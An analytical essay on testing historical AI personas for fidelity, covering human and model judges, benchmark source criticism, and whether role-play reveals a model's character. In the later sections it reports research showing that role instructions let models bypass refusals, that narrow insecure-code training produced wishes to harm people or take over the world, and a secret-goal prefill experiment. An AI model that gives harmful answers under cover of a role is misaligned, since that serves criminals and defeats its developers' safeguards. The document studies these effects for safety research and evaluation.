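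The judges in the all-human games relied mostly on word choice, typing habits, and signs of diligence and sociability. They were often overconfident. Those who chose wrongly reported an average confidence of 72%, compared with 86% for those who chose correctly. The author's friends noticed that the persona overused his emojis, and one found it suspicious that an insult got no reply, because the author "would've pushed back".

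The game doesn't test facts about the author's life. The rules barred personal questions unrelated to the topic, and friends couldn't always check the facts that came up. When the persona mentioned an Egyptian temple in a New York museum, one friend didn't know whether the author had ever been to New York. The game therefore measures how well the persona convinces a demanding audience. Wellyanto and colleagues cite an earlier study in which imitations that failed with acquaintances did far better with strangers. Museum visitors never met Lincoln, so they should be easier to convince than his friends would have been.

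### Can a model tell who is speaking?

Many role-play tests use model judges because human judges are slow and expensive. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether model judges can identify a speaker. Most questions give two lines of dialogue, the name of the first speaker, and profiles of four people who might be the second. The researchers picked the incorrect candidates for having profiles similar to the correct speaker's. The 28,565 questions come from English novels, Chinese screenplays and a series of educational videos.

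| Model judge | Ranked the right speaker first | Ranked the right speaker first or second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | 40.9% | 83.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.0% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 92.6% |

Guessing would rank the right speaker first about 25% of the time. GPT-3.5, the model Shao and colleagues used to grade their Beethoven persona, did not do much better. Twenty student volunteers averaged 90.8%.

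In one question, a character at Hogwarts recalls something that "Mr. Weasley" said. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose Ron Weasley as the speaker, reasoning that he would naturally quote his father. The speaker was actually Harry Potter, since Ron would have called his father "Dad".

The volunteers probably were better than the models, but the size of the gap between 68.8% and 90.8% is uncertain because the volunteers answered only 50 questions, all of which DeepSeek-R1 had got confidently wrong. Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes the comparison conservative, since people would do even better on the whole set, but that assumes questions that are hard for models are also hard for people. A model may be confidently wrong because it missed a plain clue, as with "Mr. Weasley", while other questions may be hard for everyone because the dialogue has few clues. The models also date from mid-2025 or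 earlier, and the newer ones with stronger reasoning generally did better, so 69% shouldn't be taken as the limit for judges in late 2026.

When a persona is meant to be Lincoln, the judge is told so and has to assess whether Lincoln's documents support the answer. Zhou and colleagues' claim that speaker identification is a prerequisite for judging role-play is therefore too strong for historical personas. Still, a judge that misses what "Mr. Weasley" implies could also miss an implication in a letter.

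### The argument that only an expert can judge

Thomas argues that model judges can't measure fidelity however well they read. His argument has three steps:

1. Fidelity is a relation between an answer and a documentary record.
2. An automatic metric sees only the model's answer, not the record.
3. Therefore an automatic metric can't judge fidelity, and a domain expert who has read the record must do so.

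He compares a persona system with no expert in its evaluation to "a thermometer that cannot read temperature".

The first step follows from what fidelity means. The second is a fair criticism of tests like InCharacter, which compare personas with fans' votes, and to some extent of judges that rely on memory. *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* tested seven models with four-choice questions on facts about 600 past societies. The best, GPT-4-Turbo, reached 46% on balanced accuracy, a measure that prevents a model from scoring well just by favouring the most common answer.

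But developers can put the record in the judge's prompt. In defending the historian Benjamin Breen's experiments with AI, the programmer Willison (2025) pointed out that Breen had given the models original documents instead of asking them to remember history. Judges also do better when they have something to compare against, as TimeChara's did with labels. The second step is therefore not true of all automatic judges.

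Giving a judge documents doesn't guarantee a good verdict, however. The judges in PersonaEval had a profile of every candidate and still made many mistakes. Someone also has to choose the right documents. With the Herndon letter, a model judge or a careful student could see that Lincoln rejected the broad presidential power that the eloquent persona claimed. But a judge with only the 1858 Charleston speech will fail a persona that correctly gives Lincoln's view of Black suffrage in April 1865. When the documents don't mention a subject, the judge has to know whether that silence means anything.

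Historians are best placed to make these decisions, but expertise isn't enough either. The historian in Wineburg's pilot session who identified Ezra Stiles as an Episcopalian got a checkable fact wrong. The argument supports the narrower conclusion that nobody can judge fidelity without the relevant part of the record, and that deciding what is relevant usually takes expertise.

Thomas's practical advice fits this narrower conclusion better than his slogan does. He wants an expert to write the questions and marking scheme and grade a reference set of answers before a persona is released. The persona would have to pass the test again whenever its developer changed the underlying model. Thomas allows an automatic metric to do "the cheap first pass" and flag answers for human review. If such a metric couldn't detect fidelity at all, flagging answers with it would be no better than picking them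 at random.

To find out why a model judge's marks differ from historians' marks, researchers could have it grade the same answers twice, once from memory and once with documents chosen by a historian. If the documents brought its marks much closer to those of historians who hadn't seen them, the problem would mostly be lack of access to the record. If they didn't, the judge would probably be interpreting the documents badly.

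### Examining a test as a source

A benchmark, or standard test for models, also needs source criticism. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five benchmarks of historical ability with conflicting results, some suggesting expert-level knowledge and others showing severe failures. He found that performance fell sharply when the test material had not appeared in the models' training data, when questions moved from Western to global history, or when models had to write answers instead of choosing from a list.

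Contamination means that test material was already in a model's training data. A high score may then reflect copying, so it isn't independent evidence of ability. The drop in scores outside Western history suggests that a benchmark can share the biases of the historical records that have survived and been digitised. The drop from multiple-choice to written answers matters most for personas, because they have to answer museum visitors in their own words.

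Hutchinson concludes that models are good at recognising patterns but can't yet reason historically. He submitted the paper in November 2025, so his conclusion applies to models that are now at least a year old. Benchmarks also differ in several ways at once, including question difficulty, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of each difference. But the three patterns are good reasons to check where a benchmark's questions came from before trusting its scores.

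PersonaEval shows why this is worth doing. Zhou and colleagues state that all its source material is human-authored, but the questions include characters' thoughts in brackets. Tom Sawyer's is "I'm torn between fear and a sense of responsibility", which doesn't sound much like Mark Twain. The novel is in the third person, so the thought was probably added when the book was turned into a dataset. These bracketed thoughts also affect the answers. In another question, Zhou and colleagues identify a speaker as Ron partly because Harry has just wondered, in brackets, why Ron doesn't understand.

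One of the paper's examples also appears to contain an error. Zhou and colleagues argue that a sarcastic speaker from *A Storm of Swords* must be Tyrion Lannister, but mark his father, Tywin, as the correct answer. The mistake may be only in the write-up, but if it is also in the test data, a judge that correctly chose Tyrion was marked wrong.

The selection of questions is also skewed. Zhou and colleagues dropped every question on which Alibaba's Qwen-max gave the right speaker a probability above 50%. Qwen-max's score of 36.1% is therefore partly a result of the selection, and they acknowledge that the set is hardest for Qwen and similar models.

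The editorial *Benchmarking and the Construction of Entities in the Humanities* (2026) argues that benchmarking in the humanities increasingly begins with deciding what is being studied, before any scoring. For a Lincoln persona, this means deciding which Lincoln the test is about and what counts as one claim.

### Dividing the work

Historians should write the questions, the reference answers and the marking scheme. They have already done similar work outside role-play. *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* introduces 414 reviewed history questions, sorted by difficulty. History experts and research assistants assembled and reviewed the data behind HiST-LLM. For personas, reference answers need context as well as correct facts. A reference for Lincoln's view of the war power should include the documents behind it, the date to which it applies, and the points that the record doesn't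 cover or that historians dispute.

Several historians should then grade the answers without knowing which system produced them, and report how often they agree, corrected for chance. Suppose two historians agree on 48 of 60 answers, or 80%. If each calls half of the answers faithful, they would agree on 50% by chance, and Cohen's kappa is 0.60. If each calls 80% faithful, chance agreement rises to 68%, and kappa falls to 0.38. Underwood and colleagues tried this kind of expert grading on period prose, and their raters disagreed fairly often.

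The testers should also mix in some of Lincoln's real arguments, rewritten in plain modern prose so that historians can't recognize them by their style. If historians reject many of these, either their marks for the persona are too harsh or the rewriting has changed the meaning.

The testers should bring in a model judge only after that, and they should check it on answers the historians have graded but the judge hasn't seen. Suppose a persona gives 1,000 answers and 200 are unfaithful. A judge that catches 90% of the unfaithful answers and wrongly flags 10% of the faithful ones would flag 180 + 80 = 260. If the historians read only those, they would have about a quarter as much to read, but they would miss 20 unfaithful answers among the 740 that passed. Those 20 might all share a fault the judge can't recognise, such as a modern idea in period wording, so historians should also read a random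 sample of the answers that pass.

Researchers have tried parts of this process too. *The RISE Humanities Data Benchmark* (2026) combines manually verified reference answers with automatic scoring on other humanities tasks. TimeChara and Chronologic compare their model judges' judgments with people's. But nobody appears to have published a study that combines historians' reference answers, several blind expert graders and a validated model judge for a historical persona. The Lincoln protocol has the questions and the marking scheme, but only one grader and no published results.

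## What faithful role-play implies for the model's own character

Historians who mark personas for fidelity will sometimes have to give top marks to hateful answers. A faithful persona of Henry Ford in 1921 is an antisemite, and a visitor may wonder what kind of model can play one so well. The usual reassurance treats the model as an actor:

1. When a model plays a part, its words are a performance.
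2. The performer keeps its own values while it performs.
3. Therefore, a faithful portrayal of a bigot reveals nothing about the model's own character.

We can check the second premise for a human actor by talking to him after the show. This is harder for a model because it isn't obvious who the actor is.

### Role-play all the way down

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes treating everything a chatbot writes as role-play. A model that has only learned to predict text becomes a chatbot when software places a short script before the user's first message, introducing a helpful assistant and giving some sample dialogue. The model continues the script in whatever way best fits its training text, so it plays the assistant just as it would play a rejected lover if the script led that way. Treating the output as role-play lets people say that the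 character believes or wants something without attributing a human mind to the model.

Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser, because it doesn't settle on a character in advance. In a game of 20 questions, a chatbot that claims to have thought of an object hasn't normally chosen one. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies. A Roosevelt persona that "remembers" where it heard its proverb probably hasn't chosen a source beforehand either, and might name a trader in one conversation and a missionary in the next.

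On this view, the first premise is true of every answer a chatbot gives, but the second premise refers to nobody. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the underlying model has beliefs, preferences, goals or an authentic voice of its own. If they are right, there is neither a hidden bigot nor a decent performer behind a repulsive persona. Even if the model is only performing, it can still cause harm, as when a user loses real money to a role-played fraudster.

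Their argument concerns base models, which are trained only to predict text. They concede that further training may make the distinction between a model and its characters less clear, and the models that museums and schools use have had extensive further training.

### Who plays the part

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extended the idea to models with further training. In their account, a model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text. Later training then selects and refines one of them, the default character they call the Assistant. They are unsure what, if anything, is behind the Assistant, and describe several possibilities, three of which have very different consequences for a model playing Himmler.

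| View | What is behind the Assistant | Consequence for a Himmler persona |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A neutral engine that simulates characters | The engine may run Himmler instead of the Assistant, without the Assistant's values |
| Actor | Another humanlike character | Someone with values plays Himmler, and may distort him |
| "Shoggoth", named after a monster from horror fiction | An alien agent with its own goals | Neither Himmler nor the Assistant shows what the agent wants |

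Only the actor view supports the reassuring argument. Even on that view, the model may play the role unfaithfully, like an actor playing Hamlet who uses the part to call for higher pay for actors.

One experiment suggests that the default character's values can affect text the model writes in someone else's voice. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message written as if by a user who was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the user would ask the model to work out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice. If it landed tails, the user would ask for a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it generally favoured the side that led to the task it preferred in other tests. The base model gave each side about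 50%.

This gives some support to the second premise, although all three views can explain it. It is also a problem for fidelity, because the same leak could soften the portrayal of a villain.

### Measuring distance from the default character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character inside three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each role had five prompts and 240 questions, which makes 1,200 answers per role. A model judge checked whether the model had really taken on the role. The researchers then averaged the numbers that the model computed internally while answering in that role. Such a list of numbers is a vector. They did the same for answers the model gave as itself, and calculated

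*v* = *a* − *r̄*,

where *a* is the average vector for the default character and *r̄* is the average for the roles the model fully took on. The result, *v*, is the assistant axis. An answer's position along it shows how close the model is to its default character. Consultants and reviewers lie near the default end, and ghosts and bards lie near the other.

Lu and colleagues tested whether a role can override a model's usual refusals by asking 1,100 harmful questions, each with an instruction to play someone likely to answer it. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the questions, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without the instruction. A model playing Himmler can express his contempt as part of the portrayal, but working instructions for an attack are just as useful to a criminal when a character gives them. A model that provides them because the role calls for it has not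 meaningfully kept its own values.

The researchers also paired each of the 275 roles with ten harmless opening questions, then followed each of the 2,750 openings with 440 harmful questions. The further the opening answer was from the default character, the more often the next answer was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for only about 15% to 27% of the variation. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the default character, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A Lincoln persona could therefore be far from the default character and still behave decently.

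A model can also move along the axis without an assigned role. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the default while helping with code, but drifted away when a user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. Requests to write in a particular authorial voice had a similar effect. But the models' position depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on their previous position. This suggests that a role in a prompt has little effect once the conversation moves on to something else, although the researchers didn't test this by ending a role.

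To hold a model near its default, they used the formula

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0),

where *h* is the model's current vector, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is its position along the axis and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. Suppose that *v* has length 1 and *τ* is 5. A vector at position 3 gives 3 − 5 = −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and moves it to 5. A vector at 7 stays where it is. Applied to several layers of the model, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence. None of these tests measured role-play, however. A museum that used the method on its Roosevelt might get a safer figure that kept reminding visitors it was a language model.

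The three models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates of harmful answers may be quite different for the leading models of late 2026. But the experiments do establish that the second premise can fail, so it has to be tested for each model and can't be assumed from the case of human actors.

### Roles in a prompt and roles in training

*Persona vectors*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, measure single traits instead of overall distance from the default. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software takes a written description of a trait and collects two groups of answers, one with the trait and one without. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average internal activations for the two groups. Adding a multiple of this vector while the model is writing strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

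Marks and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues found such vectors for evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Both prompts and training could shift a model along these vectors. A model may therefore use many of the same internal mechanisms whether it is prompted to play a villain or trained to be one. But a prompt affects only one conversation, while training changes the model itself, so a trained trait can appear when nobody has asked for it.

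Training a model to play a persona may change its beliefs only superficially, since the personas that Sturgeon and colleagues trained barely altered what the model internally treated as true. Changes in values can spread much further. After researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, the models' answers included wishes to harm people or take over the world.

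Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would have given the training answers. Someone who puts security holes in a program without being asked is probably malicious or careless, so training on such answers makes the Assistant more like that person. If the prompts explicitly request insecure code, the same answers show only obedience, and training on them doesn't make the Assistant more broadly malicious. Similarly, a child praised for bullying learns to bully, but a child praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act. A developer who trains a Ford persona should therefore include the instruction to play Ford in every example.

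### The archaic bird names

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model trained to use archaic names for birds then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. One of its answers, which Marks and colleagues mention, was that the United States has 38 states. That was true only from August 1876, when Colorado joined, to November 1889, when North and South Dakota did. Although nobody had told the model to play a Victorian, this narrow training in vocabulary had changed the period in which its default character seemed to live.

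Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. Suppose the odds that the Assistant comes from the nineteenth century start at one to a million, and that each archaic name is twice as likely to come from a speaker of that time as from a modern one. Twenty such names multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, which makes them roughly even.

A historian would object that the twenty names aren't independent evidence of when the speaker lived, since a modern birdwatcher copying from one old book would use all of them. After the first few, more names would add little, so a model that treats each one as a new clue overcounts the evidence. By the logic of the school play, a prompt that asked for names from an old bird book should prevent the change, because it would give a modern speaker a reason to use them. Marks and colleagues describe this remedy for insecure code, not for bird names.

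The bird-name case also differs from a good Lincoln persona because nobody chose a date anchor. A historian would check whether the model's other answers fit 1876 to 1889. If some fit the 1840s and others the 1890s, the training has produced a composite persona. Betley and colleagues also found that narrow training can lead a model to adopt the persona of a harmful historical figure.

The reassuring conclusion that a performance reveals "almost nothing" about the model's character therefore depends on whether someone requested the performance. Suppose that, when told to play Ford, a model with a decent default character writes a convincing antisemite 90% of the time, and a model with a bigoted one does so 95% of the time. A convincing performance then multiplies the odds that the model is bigoted by only 1.06. But suppose a visitor asks about local history, without assigning the model a role,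 and receives an antisemitic remark. If that happens 0.1% of the time with the decent model and 10% with the bigoted one, the remark multiplies the odds by 100.

### When a first-person falsehood deceives

"I am Theodore Roosevelt" is false, but hardly any visitor to Medora believes it. "I heard the proverb from a trader" is more dangerous, because a visitor who knows the speaker isn't Roosevelt may still leave thinking that Roosevelt heard the proverb from a trader. A useful test is to put the sentence in the third person and ask whether the hearer would take it as information. Hearers usually would in a presidential library, though usually not in a comedy sketch, so role-play doesn't excuse making up facts in the library.

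The test allows a persona to repeat the person's own doubtful claims, such as Roosevelt's claim that his proverb came from West Africa, but a caption should mark them as doubtful.

Shanahan and colleagues distinguish three ways a chatbot can produce a falsehood. It can make something up, repeat an error from its training while playing an honest character, or play a character who lies. Regenerating the answer helps to tell the first two apart, because inventions tend to vary while learned errors stay the same. If 20 attempts at the proverb question produce a trader, a missionary and a Harvard book, the model is inventing. If all 20 name a trader, the model may have learned the story from a text, which a historian can look for. Consistent answers don't rule out invention, though, since training may also make a model repeat the same invention.

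Deceiving someone normally requires an intention, which Shanahan and colleagues say a chatbot doesn't literally have. Any deceit would then be the responsibility of the people who built the exhibit and knew that it would invent memories. Marks and colleagues are more willing to discuss the Assistant's honesty. They expect that training it to say "I don't know" about something it knows will make it more willing to lie, and they would rather train it to say that it can't reveal the answer.

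This prediction matters for historical personas because they constantly have to profess ignorance. Marks and colleagues describe two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A model that must deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics could play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob, who really doesn't know. They present the switch as worrying because a system could conceal something without any of its characters lying. In a museum, however, the designer wants the switch, provided that visitors understand the arrangement, because a good Lincoln persona resembles Bob. A persona with a compliance gap is closer to the lying Alice.

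### What developers ask of a performer

Anthropic's constitution for Claude adopts something close to the actor view. The January 2026 version compared Claude to a good actor who makes ethical choices about which parts to play and keeps the same values in all of them. Its honesty rules applied only to sincere assertions, so lines in a role-play that a user had set up didn't count as lies. But Claude was never allowed to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asked. Claude playing Lincoln could therefore say that he was born in Kentucky, but would have to break character if a child sincerely asked whether they were talking to a person. Recognising sincerity is hard, since museum visitors also ask "Are you real?" as a joke.

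OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that it now has five main values, of which faithfulness to human intent comes first. Most of its rules are defaults that users and developers can change. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Do not lie" among the user-level rules. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that users can still explicitly override rules at that level.

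Someone who types "be Lincoln" has asked for a performance, but in a museum the developer wrote that instruction and the visitor may never have seen it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for models that understand people's intentions well enough to handle situations their instructions don't cover. Visitors to a presidential library presumably want to learn about the president, so this principle seems to favour telling them when a memory is invented, even if the developer's prompt doesn't address the issue.

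The same principles protect real people unevenly. Mowshowitz writes that the Spec's highest-level rules now put more emphasis on private personal information. This could matter when a model plays a living person or someone's late grandmother. It does little for Lincoln, whose surviving letters are public, because a false quotation damages the historical record without revealing anything private about him.

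The Spec also tells the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation, unless someone instructs it otherwise. For example, a Roosevelt persona with access to the museum's email shouldn't send a threatening letter to Congress just because a visitor has set up a scene about the canal. Mowshowitz reasonably objects that the intended effects should count as real too. The rules describe what developers want, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

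Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. In role-play, a rule can state when to drop a part, but the people who write it can't foresee every scene. Good character could guide the model in the scenes they didn't foresee, but only if the model keeps that character while playing someone else, which is the second premise.

### Thinking another person's thoughts

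Collingwood held that historians understand a past action by re-enacting the thought behind it, which is more demanding than acting. His 1939 autobiography gives the example of Admiral Nelson at Trafalgar, who was covered in decorations within range of enemy muskets and refused advice to make himself less conspicuous. To understand the refusal, the historian asks himself whether to follow the advice and reasons his way to Nelson's answer, while still knowing that he is a historian in another century. Collingwood called Nelson's thought "incapsulated" in the historian's own thinking, which keeps it from carrying over into the historian's life.

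In *The Idea of History*, Collingwood argued that re-enacting a thought includes judging it, because the historian rethinks it in light of what he knows. An actor can deliver Lincoln's argument about the war power beautifully without understanding it, but a historian who re-enacts it should be able to point out its weakest step and explain how Herndon might have replied.

Testers could likewise ask a model to leave the role after its Lincoln persona answers and assess the persona's argument. If the model repeats the persona's opinions as its own, the role has carried over into the assessment. A good assessment would show that the model can keep the two voices apart, though not that it thinks in Collingwood's sense. His theory also doesn't support inventing emotions for a persona. He limited re-enactment to thought and excluded mere sensation and feeling, so his method can't recover what Roosevelt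 felt beside the steam shovels.

A good portrayal doesn't strictly need a performer who knows more than the person portrayed. Lincoln's own answers would be the most faithful possible, and they would draw only on what he knew. A period-only model is closer to him in this respect than a modern one, but a visitor can't learn from it that a story it has just repeated is a later legend, or that historians have since found another letter.

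A modern model can use knowledge the historical figure lacked to check its portrayal. For example, it has to know when Whewell coined "scientist" to avoid using the word when playing Newton. Recent models can also often recognise pastiche in their own drafts. But the same knowledge introduces hindsight, and some models have also become less accurate when playing a role. A designer can get some of the benefit with less risk by having one model play the figure and another check each answer against dated documents before the visitor hears it.

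### Source criticism of the default character

So far, the default character has stood in for the actor's real self. In *the void*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025) questions whether it should. According to the summary of the essay in *Jan's Shortform*, developers first asked models to predict the words of a helpful AI assistant when the training text contained no such assistant. The instructions gave few details about the assistant, so the character was mostly blank. Its details came later, as people wrote about chatbots and this writing entered the training text of the next models.

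Some of the technical evidence fits this account. Marks and colleagues note that in 2021 researchers made an early assistant by putting just fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. Lu and colleagues found that the assistant axis also works in base models. When they pushed two of these models towards the Assistant end, the models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The default character therefore seems to be partly a composite, with the AI persona built on older human characters.

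A historian can ask where a model's statements come from. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", phrases that come from human authors. They also started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about a secret goal, and the model completed the line by giving the goal as making paperclips. This is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and the researchers think it very unlikely that training had rewarded such a goal. The answer is therefore much better evidence of what the model had read than of what it was trying to do.

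If models from two companies describe their inner lives in the same words, they don't count as two independent sources, because both have probably learned from the same writing about chatbots. The default character also has a tendency, or bias, because its developer chooses which answers to reward and then sells the result. A company could train a model to say that it has no emotions, or that it is always eager to help, and neither statement would be evidence that it was true. Marks, Lindsey and Olah's account needs some of the same caution because it comes from the company that makes Claude, although they also present the evidence against it.

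One objection is that source criticism needs an original. A Lincoln persona can misrepresent Lincoln, but no Claude existed before training for Claude's answers to misrepresent. Marks and colleagues even suggest that Anthropic's constitution helps to create the character it describes. A tester can check the character's fidelity to the constitution, as a historian compares a law with what people did under it, but agreement would show only that the training worked. Questions about provenance and tendency don't depend on an original, so they still apply.

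Kind (2025) argues in *Humans Are Voids Too* that people are less different from chatbots than they like to think, because people also improvise, speak differently in different groups, and in a sense choose the character they speak as. Historians would agree that a memoir is a performance, but they can check it against receipts, letters and other people's recollections. For a model, the nearest equivalents are its behaviour when it isn't describing itself and measurements of its internals. Both are better evidence about its character than anything it writes in the first person.

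Readers of nostalgebraist's essay *the void* also disagreed about how much public writing shapes the character. One commenter argued that many different characters would behave well throughout training, so texts about AI could determine which of them a model ends up with. Another, evhub, agreed with most of the essay but doubted that discussing future AI misbehaviour has a substantial effect. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues that counts against this doubt. Adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the training text made the finished model behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. But the researchers deliberately increased the share of such texts, so the result doesn't show how much ordinary public discussion matters.

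Texts aren't the only source of the default character. Marks and colleagues report that later training adds some internal features that base models lack, often connected with refusals or with questions about the model's emotions. In one study these made up less than 1% of the features, but even a small share could have a large effect. Developers also do far more of this training now than they did in 2021. The default character began as fourteen sample conversations and is now much more definite, and it is the character most likely to return when a visitor stops talking to Lincoln.
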